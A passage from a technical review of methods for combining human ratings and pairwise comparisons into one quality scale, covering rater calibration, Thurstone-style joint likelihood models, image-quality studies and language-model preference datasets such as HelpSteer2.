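A rating can carry more information than a comparison even when it contains more error. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the squared error of the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate under both methods as data accumulate. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each one is, and collecting more labels of both kinds doesn't change that. The paper also estimated the true values from groups of five workers. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330), but the two were nearly equal for spelling mistakes (0.358 and 0.350).

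Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found that neither ratings nor pairwise comparisons of machine translations were clearly more reliable. In their study, 16 university students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Between raters, alpha was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. When students judged some items a second time, their agreement with themselves averaged 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for comparisons, but with so few students this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

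Agreement depended more on who the raters were than on whether they gave ratings or comparisons. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent students raised agreement on ratings to 0.51, and keeping only the five most self-consistent comparers raised agreement on comparisons to 0.39. Kreutzer and colleagues chose these cut-offs after seeing the data, so the gains are probably overstated.

They also trained a small reward model on each kind of label. The one trained on ratings tracked an automatic measure of translation quality better, with a rank correlation of 0.22 against 0.13. However, raters had given two scores for every comparison. The result shows that ratings can be the better training data, at least when many people rate each item and the analyst averages their scores. But it dates from 2018 and comes from small networks, whereas modern reward models start from large pretrained language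 models.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

People may also judge answers differently when they rate them than when they compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the answers in each pair, with the option of a tie. Four workers labelled each item, and the main analysis combined three of their labels. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting equal ratings as a tie.

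| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, a winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| A winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two forms produced different verdicts for 59.4% of pairs. In most of these cases, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs.

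Still, the agreement is poor. The two sets of verdicts matched on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given the same shares of ties and wins. When both forms gave a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth worker's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others. They found 62.7% agreement, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. The table above gives 63% when counted the same way, so ratings matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. Combined verdicts should be less noisy than one person's, so the form of feedback may also have some effect. Measuring that effect would require knowing how well two groups agree when both use the same form.

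Workers' explanations suggest that the criteria they use sometimes differ between rating and comparing, but not in a consistent direction. For one pair of answers, raters gave the denser answer a higher score, while comparers preferred the more accurate one. For another pair, comparers preferred the denser answer and raters marked it down.

The same experiment with GPT-3.5 as the rater gave 58% disagreement over 42,000 comparisons, again mostly because of ties. A smaller test with GPT-4 gave 50%. Both models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current models from these figures.

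Bansal and colleagues also found that which reward model appears better can depend on whether people rate or compare the answers in the test. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. Evidence that one kind of label trains better reward models therefore needs to come from both kinds of test.

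### Standardising, and how it can mislead

The simplest fix is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by their standard deviation. Every rater then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes differences in how harshly raters score and how widely they spread their scores. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, this raised agreement on ratings from 0.23 to 0.28, slightly above agreement on comparisons. Machine translation researchers have relied heavily on this method. As Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn recount in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* (2018), the field's main annual competition moved from 5-point ratings to rankings and then to direct assessment, where annotators score each translation with a slider from 0 to 100. Organisers then standardise each annotator's scores.

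Standardising assumes that every rater received equally good answers, with an equally wide range of quality. This held in Kreutzer and colleagues' study, where the students all rated the same translations. Suppose instead that rater 1 scores three answers from a strong model and rater 2 scores three from a weak one. Both raters' scores equal the true qualities, and each set has a standard deviation of 1.

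| True quality and rating | Rater 1, standardised | Rater 2, standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1 | |
| 4 | 0 | |
| 3 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | | 0 |
| 1 | | −1 |

The two answers of quality 3 now have scores of −1 and +1. The weak model's best answer outranks the strong model's second-best, and on average the two models look equally good. Standardising introduced all three errors into ratings that had none.

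Chance differences in which answers each rater gets can cause a milder version of the same problem. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, raters' averages over ten random answers have a standard deviation of about 0.32, even when all raters are equally severe. Subtracting each rater's average removes differences in severity but adds an error of about that size, so it makes scores less accurate when severities differ by less than that. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

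### Repairs that use more information

Random-effects models avoid some of this damage by making only small corrections for raters with few ratings. They do this by treating severities as draws from a normal distribution and estimating its variance. Suppose that variance is 0.25 and the noise in each rating has a variance of 1. If a rater scores answers of known quality an average of 1 point too high, the model lowers that rater's scores by $n/(n+4)$ points after $n$ ratings. The correction is 0.5 points after four ratings and 0.9 after 36.

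The method needs raters to score some of the same answers. In the table above, the two raters have no answers in common, so their scores alone can't show whether rater 1 is lenient or had better answers. The standard random-effects model assumes that a rater's severity is unrelated to the quality of the answers they receive. Li and colleagues met this condition by having all 12 of their human raters score every item. A developer with 10,000 prompts can't do that, but can give some answers to several raters. Comparisons can also link raters. In the table, rater 1's lowest score and rater 2's highest score are both 3. If those two answers respond to the same prompt and people judge them equally good, that is evidence that the two raters mean the same thing by a 3.

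Anchor items, which are unrelated to anchoring bias, are answers with known scores that a developer mixes in with the rest. A rater's average error on them estimates the rater's severity, and repeating them through the day reveals drift. If the noise in a rater's scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 16 anchor items measure severity with a standard error of 0.2. Wang and Pananjady note that GRE graders receive occasional calibration essays, and feedback when they stray. The method depends on the known scores being right and on raters treating anchor items like any other answer, though a rater who recognises them may take more care.

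Personal thresholds account for both a rater's severity and unequal steps between their scores. They are the most flexible of these corrections but need the most data. A rater who has never given a 1 provides almost no information about where they draw the line between 1 and 2, so the model has to estimate that threshold from other raters' scores. The model also treats thresholds as fixed over time unless it includes drift.

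Wang and Shah prove that keeping only each rater's ranking and discarding the scores loses information, even if raters' scales could be distorted in any way. Suppose two reviewers each score a different one of two answers, assigned at random. A lenient reviewer would give the better answer 5 and the worse one 4, while a strict reviewer would give them 2 and 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better answer, it scores 5 and the worse one scores 1, so the order is right and the gap is 4. Otherwise, the better answer scores 2 and the worse one scores 4, so the order is wrong and the gap is 2.

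As long as both reviewers score better answers higher, the gap between the two scores is always larger when the higher-scoring answer is the better one. A method that picks the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap is large can therefore beat a coin toss. One of Wang and Shah's rules picks it with probability $(1+w)/2$, where $w = \text{gap}/(\text{gap}+1)$. Here the rule would be right 90% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second, or 53% overall, while always picking the higher score would be right half the time. The gain is small, but it shows that scores contain some information beyond each rater's ranking even when we know nothing about the raters' scales.

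### When the rater is a language model

Language models, which developers now often use as raters, also have problems with scales. Li and colleagues asked 12 graduate students and six language models to score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

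These differences are modest, and 0–5 wasn't best for every kind of item. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots and the closest of the six sources to reward-model data, 0–10 did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), but that result rests on only 25 items. There is firmer evidence that a model's scores on different scales don't always match after conversion to the same range. Agreement between a model's own scores on the three scales averaged 0.74 on MT-Bench, so rescaling alone isn't enough to justify pooling ratings from different scales.

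Reference examples give a model something like an anchor item. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had models score four answers to each of 1,753 prompts and checked whether the correct answer scored highest. Adding one scored example to the instructions raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points from a baseline of 71.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding an example then made no real difference. This suggests that noise was a bigger problem than an unsteady scale. But they only compared answers within each prompt, so a reference example might still help keep scores comparable across prompts.

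Comparisons with a fixed reference also depend on which reference is chosen. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 language models by comparing each one's answers with a single reference model's. Middling models made the best references. When the reference was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those results gave almost no information about how the others ranked.

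## One quality scale estimated from both kinds of label

A joint model estimates each answer's quality in one fit, by finding the qualities that make all the ratings and comparisons together most probable. Unlike a simple average of separate estimates from each kind of label, it accounts for their different units and noise, and it can include answers that have only one kind.

Most of this work comes from image and video research, where engineers need to score how badly compression or noise has damaged a picture. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) presents the model that several later studies build on.

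### The joint likelihood

The comparison half of the model is Thurstone's Case V. With $q_i$ for the quality of item $i$ and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of people's impressions around it, the chance of preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

The data can't determine the unit of quality, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 1.0484. That makes the denominator 1.4826, and a gap of one unit then means that 75% of people prefer the better item. If $w_{ij}$ people choose $i$ and $w_{ji}$ choose $j$, the probability of that split is binomial:

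$$\binom{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}{w_{ij}}\,p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{w_{ji}}.$$

The rating half needs a conversion between units, which the model takes to be a straight line. If person $k$ gives item $i$ the rating $m_{ik}$, then

$$a\,m_{ik}+b=q_i+\varepsilon_{ik},$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_{ik}$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $c\sigma$. The slope $a$ is the number of quality units in one rating point, and the shift $b$ lines up the two zeros. The noise ratio $c$ allows ratings to be more or less noisy than comparisons. The probability density of the rating is

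$$f(m_{ik})=\frac{|a|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,c\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a\,m_{ik}+b-q_i)^2}{2c^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

A wide normal prior centred on the average quality $\bar q$ keeps the estimated quality gap between two items finite when everyone prefers the same one. One item also needs a fixed score, such as $q_1=0$, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In image research, the fixed item is usually the undamaged original.

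A computer then searches for the values of $q$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ that maximise the sum of the logarithms. Leaving out constants, and with $N$ items, that sum is

$$\sum_{i<j}\big[w_{ij}\log p_{ij}+w_{ji}\log(1-p_{ij})\big]+\sum_{i,k}\log f(m_{ik})-\sum_i\frac{(q_i-\bar q)^2}{N\sigma^2}.$$

The model can handle missing labels because an item without ratings has no term in the second sum. Its published code, *pwcmp rating unified*, includes a small example with one item that has only ratings and another that has only comparisons, and both get a score on the common scale. But the model has no term for a rater's severity, so it treats differences between strict and lenient raters as noise.

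### What the noise ratio measures

In the equations above, $c$ is the ratio of the noise in one rating to the noise in one impression in a comparison, with both measured in units of quality. A value of 1.5 means that the rating is 50% noisier. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues interpret their results this way, but their equation gives ratings a standard deviation of $c\sigma$ in points on the rating form, which is $ac\sigma$ in units of quality. The ratio they discuss would then be $ac$, not $c$.

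Their published numbers fit the discussion better than they fit the equation. In their video data, scores covering about 80 points on the rating form cover about 10 units of quality, so a unit is worth roughly eight points. They report a $c$ of 1.5. If $c$ is a ratio in units of quality, the spread of ratings is about 13 points out of 100, which is believable. If $c$ is defined as in the equation, the spread is only 1.6 points, and people don't agree that closely.

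The printed density also omits the factor $|a|$. If it is missing, the fit can improve without limit as $a$ shrinks to zero, because every converted rating then lands on the same point with almost no noise. The published estimates show no sign of this collapse, but code written from the printed formula needs the factor to rule it out.

### An example by hand

Suppose seven of ten people prefer answer A to answer B. The point on the normal curve with 70% of the area below it is 0.524, and multiplying this by 1.4826 gives a gap of 0.78 units. Ten people also rate each answer, and their converted ratings give a gap of 0.60 units, with $c=1.24$.

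To combine the two estimates, we need the standard error of each. A share of 70% from ten votes has a standard error of 0.145. Dividing by the height of the normal curve at its 70th percentile (0.348) and multiplying by 1.4826 converts this to 0.62 units. Each rating has a standard deviation of $1.24\times1.0484=1.30$ units, so the average of ten ratings has a standard error of 0.41, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.58.

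Each estimate gets a weight of one over its squared error, which is 2.62 for the comparisons and 2.96 for the ratings:

$$\frac{2.62\times0.78+2.96\times0.60}{2.62+2.96}\approx0.68.$$

The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.42, smaller than that of either estimate alone. Maximising the exact likelihood for the gap also gives 0.68. With so few labels, the answers could easily be equally good.

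This calculation treats the slope $a$ and the noise ratio as known, but they cannot be estimated from only two answers. If $a$ were free, we could choose a slope that made the rating gap exactly 0.78, and the ratings would add nothing. They help only because many items share one slope. Once the line has been fitted to hundreds of items, the ratings of any particular pair can disagree with its comparisons and change the estimate.

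The weights are nearly equal because a comparison records which impression was higher but not by how much. For two items of similar quality, $n$ comparisons are as informative as $n$ ratings of each item when $c=\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest estimating $c$ in a pilot study, then collecting ratings if it is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. That rule favors comparisons slightly too much, since ratings of similar items are still more informative when $c$ is between 1 and about 1.25. It also ignores how long each kind of label takes to collect.

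### What the model found

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fitted the model to three collections. The HDR set contains compressed high-dynamic-range videos, and TID2013 and LIVE contain damaged photographs.

| Collection | Items | Noise ratio $c$ | Seconds per rating | Seconds per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDR video | 60 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| TID2013 | over 3,000 | 1.24 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| LIVE | 779 | 0.8 | – | – |

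The video times exclude ten seconds of mandatory viewing. Ratings were noisier than comparisons in the first two collections but less noisy in LIVE, so neither kind of label is always more precise, even within one type of task.

Adding ratings hardly changed the scale in the first two collections. Scores estimated from both kinds of label together had a rank correlation of 0.998 with scores from comparisons alone. This is expected for TID2013, because the ratings covered only 175 images, while there were more than 500,000 original comparisons.

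Another test used tasks from the Berkeley experiments by Shah and colleagues, where the true values are known. The table shows root mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Task | Ratings alone | Comparisons alone | Both | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between cities | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.911 |
| Age of a person | 0.442 | – | 0.388 | 0.762 |
| Pitch of a piano note | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 | 1.737 |
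| Number of spelling mistakes | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 | 0.810 |

Using both kinds of label was best on only two of the four tasks, distances and ages. For piano notes it was slightly worse than using comparisons alone, and for spelling mistakes it was clearly worse than using ratings alone. All three methods ordered the spelling texts equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.667, so adding comparisons only made the gaps between the texts' scores less accurate. A correct model can do worse on one small dataset by chance, but it should do better on average, especially when it has all the labels the other two methods used.

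The simulations made a fairer comparison by fixing the time available for collecting labels. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues took the estimated qualities of 30 images as the truth and generated artificial labels from them. In the mixed condition, half the simulated people rated images and half compared them. At every noise ratio tested (0.5, 1, 1.24 and 2), the less noisy kind of label did best and the mixture came second. Mixing is therefore a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know which kind is noisier.

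### Joining separate pieces

The age task has no result for comparisons alone because its graph of comparisons was in separate pieces. Ratings joined them. This is the same problem that prompt constants cause in reward modelling, and the simulations covered it directly. With ten simulated people and a noise ratio of 1.24, the results were:

| Labels | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.367 | 2,310 |
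| Comparisons, connected graph | 0.200 | 4,590 |
| Both, graph in two pieces and a fifth of ratings missing | 0.207 | 4,677 |

Ratings replaced the missing links with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the gap between ratings and comparisons comes from the shorter time, but 20 raters still had an error of 0.277 after taking 4,620 seconds. The result is encouraging for datasets with thousands of prompts, though two large pieces are much easier to join than thousands of tiny ones. The simulated ratings also followed the model perfectly, so no rater was strict about one piece and lenient about the other.

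*Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) merges four whole datasets onto one quality scale, with 4,159 images, 571,215 comparisons and 27,676 ratings. It gives each dataset its own slope, shift and noise ratio, because a rating of 4 in one may not mean the same quality as a 4 in another. Only 6,000 of the comparisons were new, collected from 20 people to link the datasets.

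Mikhailiuk and colleagues then checked the merged scale on comparisons between collections that they had left out of the fit. Differences in score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the share of people preferring the better image. An older method, which aligns ratings with the help of automatic quality measures, reached 0.56. It did not use any comparisons between collections, so much of the advantage probably comes from the new data rather than the model. They also trained one neural network on all four collections, with a separate linear fit for each, hoping this would align the collections without linking comparisons, but its correlation was 0.27.

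### Other models for the same job

The normal density treats a rating as a point on a continuous line, which suits a slider from 0 to 100 better than a form with five boxes. An earlier model by Ye and Doermann, from 2014, uses thresholds $\tau$ instead, so the chance of a 4 is

$$P(4)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_4-q_i}{c\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_3-q_i}{c\sigma}\right).$$

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues avoided thresholds because they make the model harder to fit and don't suit ratings given on a slider. Thresholds are probably the better choice for reward models, because most language model ratings use scales with only a few steps, which may be unequal.

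Gushchin, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley–Terry version in *LEHA-CVQAD*, a dataset of 6,240 compressed videos. They collected about 1.8 million comparisons from more than 15,000 people. In each group of videos, they collected ratings only for the original and for the videos that the comparisons ranked best, middle and worst. Ratings spread across the whole range fix the line with few labels. To get logistic noise in comparisons, they assume that single impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. They apply the same skewed shape to ratings, which makes an unusually high rating more probable than an equally extreme low one, but there is no reason to expect this from the way rating forms work. Their $c$ is a ratio in units of quality, and they report no value for it. They support the fusion by showing that the fused scores correlate highly with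 the scores from comparisons, but the fused scores are partly computed from those same comparisons.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, turn ratings into comparisons with an imaginary item. The item's quality $\theta_0$ marks the line between a favourable and an unfavourable rating, and the fit estimates it along with everything else. An item of quality $\theta_i$ receives the rating $t$ with probability proportional to

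$$g(t)\,e^{t(\theta_i-\theta_0)},$$

where $g$ describes how ratings would spread for an item exactly on the line. With a like-or-dislike button, this is just the Bradley–Terry formula with $\theta_0$ as the opponent. Fageot and colleagues prove that the fit always has exactly one best solution, that raising a rating never lowers an item relative to the line, and that a single label can move the scores only by a limited amount. In return, the analyst has to choose the shape and spread of $g$ beforehand, whereas the 2019 model learns its slope and noise ratio from the data.

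They also report that collecting both kinds of label beats spending the same budget on either one alone when the order of the best items matters most and the developer aims the comparisons at those items. Ratings identify the top group cheaply, and comparisons then put its members in order, which ratings can't do if the form has a maximum score. The earlier simulations found no such gain, but they measured accuracy across all the items, so the two results are compatible. Both results come from artificial labels.

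All the models so far can give every item its own free score, so labels on one item provide little information about a similar one. A Gaussian process adds a prior under which items with similar features tend to have similar qualities, so it can score items that have no labels. Fageot and colleagues' model includes a simple case of this, in which quality is a weighted sum of features with a normal prior on the weights. Reward models go further and replace the item scores with a neural network.

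Peer review has a milder form of the problem. Because reviewers give whole-number scores, many papers tie, so some conferences also ask for a ranking. Suppose a reviewer gives three papers a 6 and also ranks them. If a 6 is equally likely to mean any value between 5.5 and 6.5, the best estimates for the three papers, from first to last, are 6.25, 6 and 5.75. The ranking adjusts each estimate only within the range the paper's score allows.

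### Comparing only what the ratings left unclear

If ratings are good at measuring large differences and comparisons at measuring small ones, there is no need to compare every pair. Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, tried this on 144 damaged light fields, which are pictures that record a scene from many viewpoints. Fifty people rated each one against the original as "the same", "slightly worse", "worse" or "much worse". Each person then compared at most 200 pairs in which they had rated both light fields "slightly worse" or both "worse".

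Mahmoudpour and colleagues combined the ratings and comparisons by turning the ratings into votes. If a person rated $i$ above $j$, that counted as a vote for $i$, and equal ratings counted as half a vote each. If the person had also compared a tied pair directly, their choice replaced the half votes. A Thurstone model then converted all the votes into scores.

The comparisons changed the overall order very little, and scores with and without them had a rank correlation of 0.984. To see whether the small changes were improvements, Mahmoudpour and colleagues left out one person at a time and used everyone else's scores to predict that person's choices. Over all 9,378 choices, adding the comparisons raised the total log-likelihood by 572.92, with a gain in each of the eight scenes.

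The predictions were still poor in absolute terms. The average log-likelihood per choice rose from −1.12 to −1.06, but predicting 50% every time would have scored −0.69. On a geometric average, the fused scores gave the option people chose a probability of only 35%. The test was hard by design, since it contained only pairs that the person being predicted had rated alike. The scores reflect what the whole group saw, so they probably predict larger differences than that person could see. The fused scale therefore orders close items better than the rating scale does, but the gaps between its scores can't be read as probabilities for those pairs.

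### Ratings as anchors

A different approach takes the order from comparisons and uses a few trusted ratings to set the scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. Each expert judged brush technique, colour, composition, mood and overall quality separately. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After two days' rest, each expert compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

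The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores varied, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. In the comparisons, one expert never called a tie, while another did so 25.7% of the time. Every expert chose the painting labelled A more than half the time, and one chose it in 70% of pairs, which suggests a position bias unless the better paintings appeared as A more often. When experts saw the same pair twice, they gave the same verdict 78% to 93% of the time.

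Experts agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. But each expert's ranking was based on 612 judgements for comparisons and only 50 for ratings. Converting the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs gives a fairer test. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings.

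To gain that advantage, the experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons, compared with about 7 on ratings. All 15 experts could rate every painting in their categories in the time that one of them needed for comparisons. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a much larger panel of raters would have done as well for the same money.

Their fusion works separately on each category and criterion:

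1. Choose up to six anchors, two paintings each for the scores 2, 3 and 4, taking those whose ratings the experts agreed on most.
2. Run Elo, the chess rating system. Every painting starts at 1,500 points, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner. A win over an equally rated painting earns 16 points at first.
3. After each pass through the comparisons, move every anchor 15% of the way to a target. Targets for neighbouring scores are 400 points apart. Repeat for 150 passes.
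4. Convert points $q$ into scores with an S-shaped curve, $1+4\,\sigma(uq+v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The anchors from all the groups together determine $u$ and $v$.

This method uses the ratings of at least 44 of the 50 paintings only to choose the anchors. A joint likelihood would have used all the ratings to estimate quality, with less weight if they were noisy.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues replaced Elo with a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties, and kept the same anchors. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by 0.157 points on average. Without anchors, the difference rose to 0.282 points and the rank correlation to 0.999. So the anchors affected the scale but barely changed the order, as we would expect, since comparisons alone don't determine the scale. The close match isn't strong evidence that the scores are right, because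 both methods used the same comparisons and anchors, and Zhao and colleagues chose the 400-point spacing after seeing which settings made the methods agree.

They then trained a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to score paintings, using pseudo-scores built from the model's own comparisons instead of human labels. Training raised its rank correlation with the fused scores from 0.504 to 0.709, and with the experts' average ratings, which were not used to build the pseudo-scores, from 0.461 to 0.621. Before this training, the model gave paintings an average of 4.48 out of 5. Afterward it gave 2.84, close to the experts' 3.06.

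### Whether a straight line is enough

A straight line fitted the relationship between ratings and quality well in the image studies. Ratings and comparison scores had a rank correlation of 0.971 for the HDR videos and 0.92 for TID2013. In TID2013, the line fitted all but the most damaged images, which got lower quality scores from comparisons than from ratings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to justify a curve.

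We would expect a bend at the ends, since a form has a lowest and a highest score and quality doesn't. In Zhao and colleagues' S-shaped curve, where $x$ is the value inside the curve, going from $x=0$ to $x=1$ raises the score from 3 to 3.92, but going from 2 to 3 raises it only from 4.52 to 4.81. A straight line fitted to the middle would make the second gap look about a third of its real size, and the joint fit would then shrink it even if the comparisons had measured it correctly. This error matters most at the top end because reward models often have to choose among good answers. Using thresholds or an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line would avoid most of it.

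The assumption that both kinds of label reflect the same quality is riskier for answers than for pictures, because people may weigh an answer's features differently when rating than when comparing. Suppose answer X has 3 points for accuracy and 1 for style, answer Y has 2 and 3, and accuracy always has a weight of 1. If people give style a weight of 0.25 when rating, X wins by 0.5. If they give it a weight of 0.75 when comparing, Y wins by 0.5. A joint model that weights both kinds of label equally would estimate the gap as zero, and more labels would only reduce the uncertainty around that estimate.

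If ratings and comparisons measure partly different qualities, one number can't represent both, and no slope or shift can fix this. A developer can check for this problem by fitting the two kinds of label separately and seeing whether their disagreements follow some feature such as length. For example, long answers might do better in comparisons than their ratings predict.

Case V also assumes equal noise for every pair, which seems doubtful for comparisons between different scenes. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this assumption with ten people and ten groups of images. They found no clear difference in noise between easy pairs and pairs from different scenes, though an experiment of that size could have detected only a large difference.

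### Counting one opinion twice

Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that errors in ratings are independent of errors in comparisons, as Mikhailiuk and colleagues state. This assumption is reasonable when different people give the two kinds of label, but it usually fails when the same people give both. For example, an expert who dislikes a school of painting will rate its works low and also vote against them in comparisons. The two-day break used by Zhao and colleagues doesn't change experts' tastes, though it does make them less likely to remember their scores.

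In the worked example, the two estimates had standard errors of 0.62 and 0.58. The joint fit gives the combined estimate a standard error of 0.42, however correlated the two errors are. If their correlation is 0.5, the real standard error is 0.52. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.60, and collecting the second kind of label did not make the estimate more precise.

Turning ratings into votes makes the double counting worse. In Mahmoudpour and colleagues' data, some scenes have 15 damaged versions, so a person's 15 ratings become 105 votes. One careless rating can produce up to 14 wrong votes, which the Thurstone model treats as independent errors. The scores may still be good, but error bars calculated from the number of votes would be far too narrow.

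Giving the two tasks to different people is the cleanest way to keep one person's opinions from affecting both kinds of label. If one group has to do both, the model can include a personal deviation $u_{ik}$ for person $k$'s opinion of item $i$. Their converted rating is then $q_i+u_{ik}$ plus noise, and their comparison depends on $(q_i+u_{ik})-(q_j+u_{jk})$, so the model accounts for the error the two labels share. A simpler option is to bootstrap by person, which means drawing people at random with replacement, keeping all the labels of everyone drawn, refitting the model, and repeating this a few hundred times. Because each person's ratings and comparisons stay together, the spread of the results gives a standard error that accounts for personal differences in taste. It doesn't reveal a bias that everyone shares, such as a preference for long answers, because that bias would be in every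 sample.

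## Language model datasets with both ratings and comparisons

A joint model works best when different people rate and compare the same answers, but public datasets for language models rarely provide this. The main source of both labels is a pair of Nvidia releases. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides ratings of two answers to each of 10,681 prompts, and HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang and colleagues) added comparisons a few months later. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also provides both labels for a small part of Infinity-Chat, a collection of prompts.

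Other well-known datasets have only one kind of label. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains GPT-4's ratings of answers and pairs derived from those ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has ratings from people but no separate comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has only graded comparisons.

| Dataset | Labels | Size | Who judged |
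|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 with HelpSteer2-Preference | Ratings from 0 to 4, then a graded comparison | 10,681 pairs with ratings, 7,118 with a usable preference | 3–5 annotators per pair |
| Infinity-Chat | Ratings from 1 to 5, and strong or weak preferences, in separate tasks | 18,750 ratings, 12,500 comparisons | 25 people per item |
| UltraFeedback | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 255,864 answers, converted into 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 |
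| PRISM | Ratings from 1 to 100 | 68,371 answers | 1,500 people, each rating their own conversations |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Graded comparison | 40,476 pairs | 3–5 annotators per pair |

### HelpSteer2: ratings first, then a comparison

Most HelpSteer2 prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Wang, Dong and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, because they didn't expect their roughly 1,000 US annotators to judge them. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers and scored the answers one after the other for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Three annotators judged each pair at first, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, for an average of 3.41 annotators per pair.

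After rating both answers, the annotator compared them. The form offered "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction, which Wang and colleagues coded from −3 to 3. A seventh option was "neither response is valid". They left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Annotators who still saw no difference had to choose the shorter answer, so some slight preferences reflect only length.

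The guidelines also tied each grade to particular faults. "Much better" applied when only one answer was correct, and "slightly better" only when the answers were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. Because the grades depend partly on these rules, the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same increase in quality as the step from 2 to 3.

The label "Neither response is valid" is an absolute judgement on a comparison form, since it means both answers fall below a minimum standard. In the guidelines' example, both answers give the wrong time in Singapore. Such labels could help determine prompt constants, but Wang and colleagues left them out of the data.

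They then filtered the remaining comparisons:

1. Keep the three annotations of each pair that are closest to one another.
2. Drop the pair if those three span more than 2 points. For example, with annotations of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. They span 4 points, so the pair goes. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three annotations and round to the nearest whole number.
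4. Drop the pair if the result is 0.

The last step removed 22% of the 9,125 pairs and left 7,118, of which 6,766 are for training and 352 for validation.

### Agreement that comes from the filter

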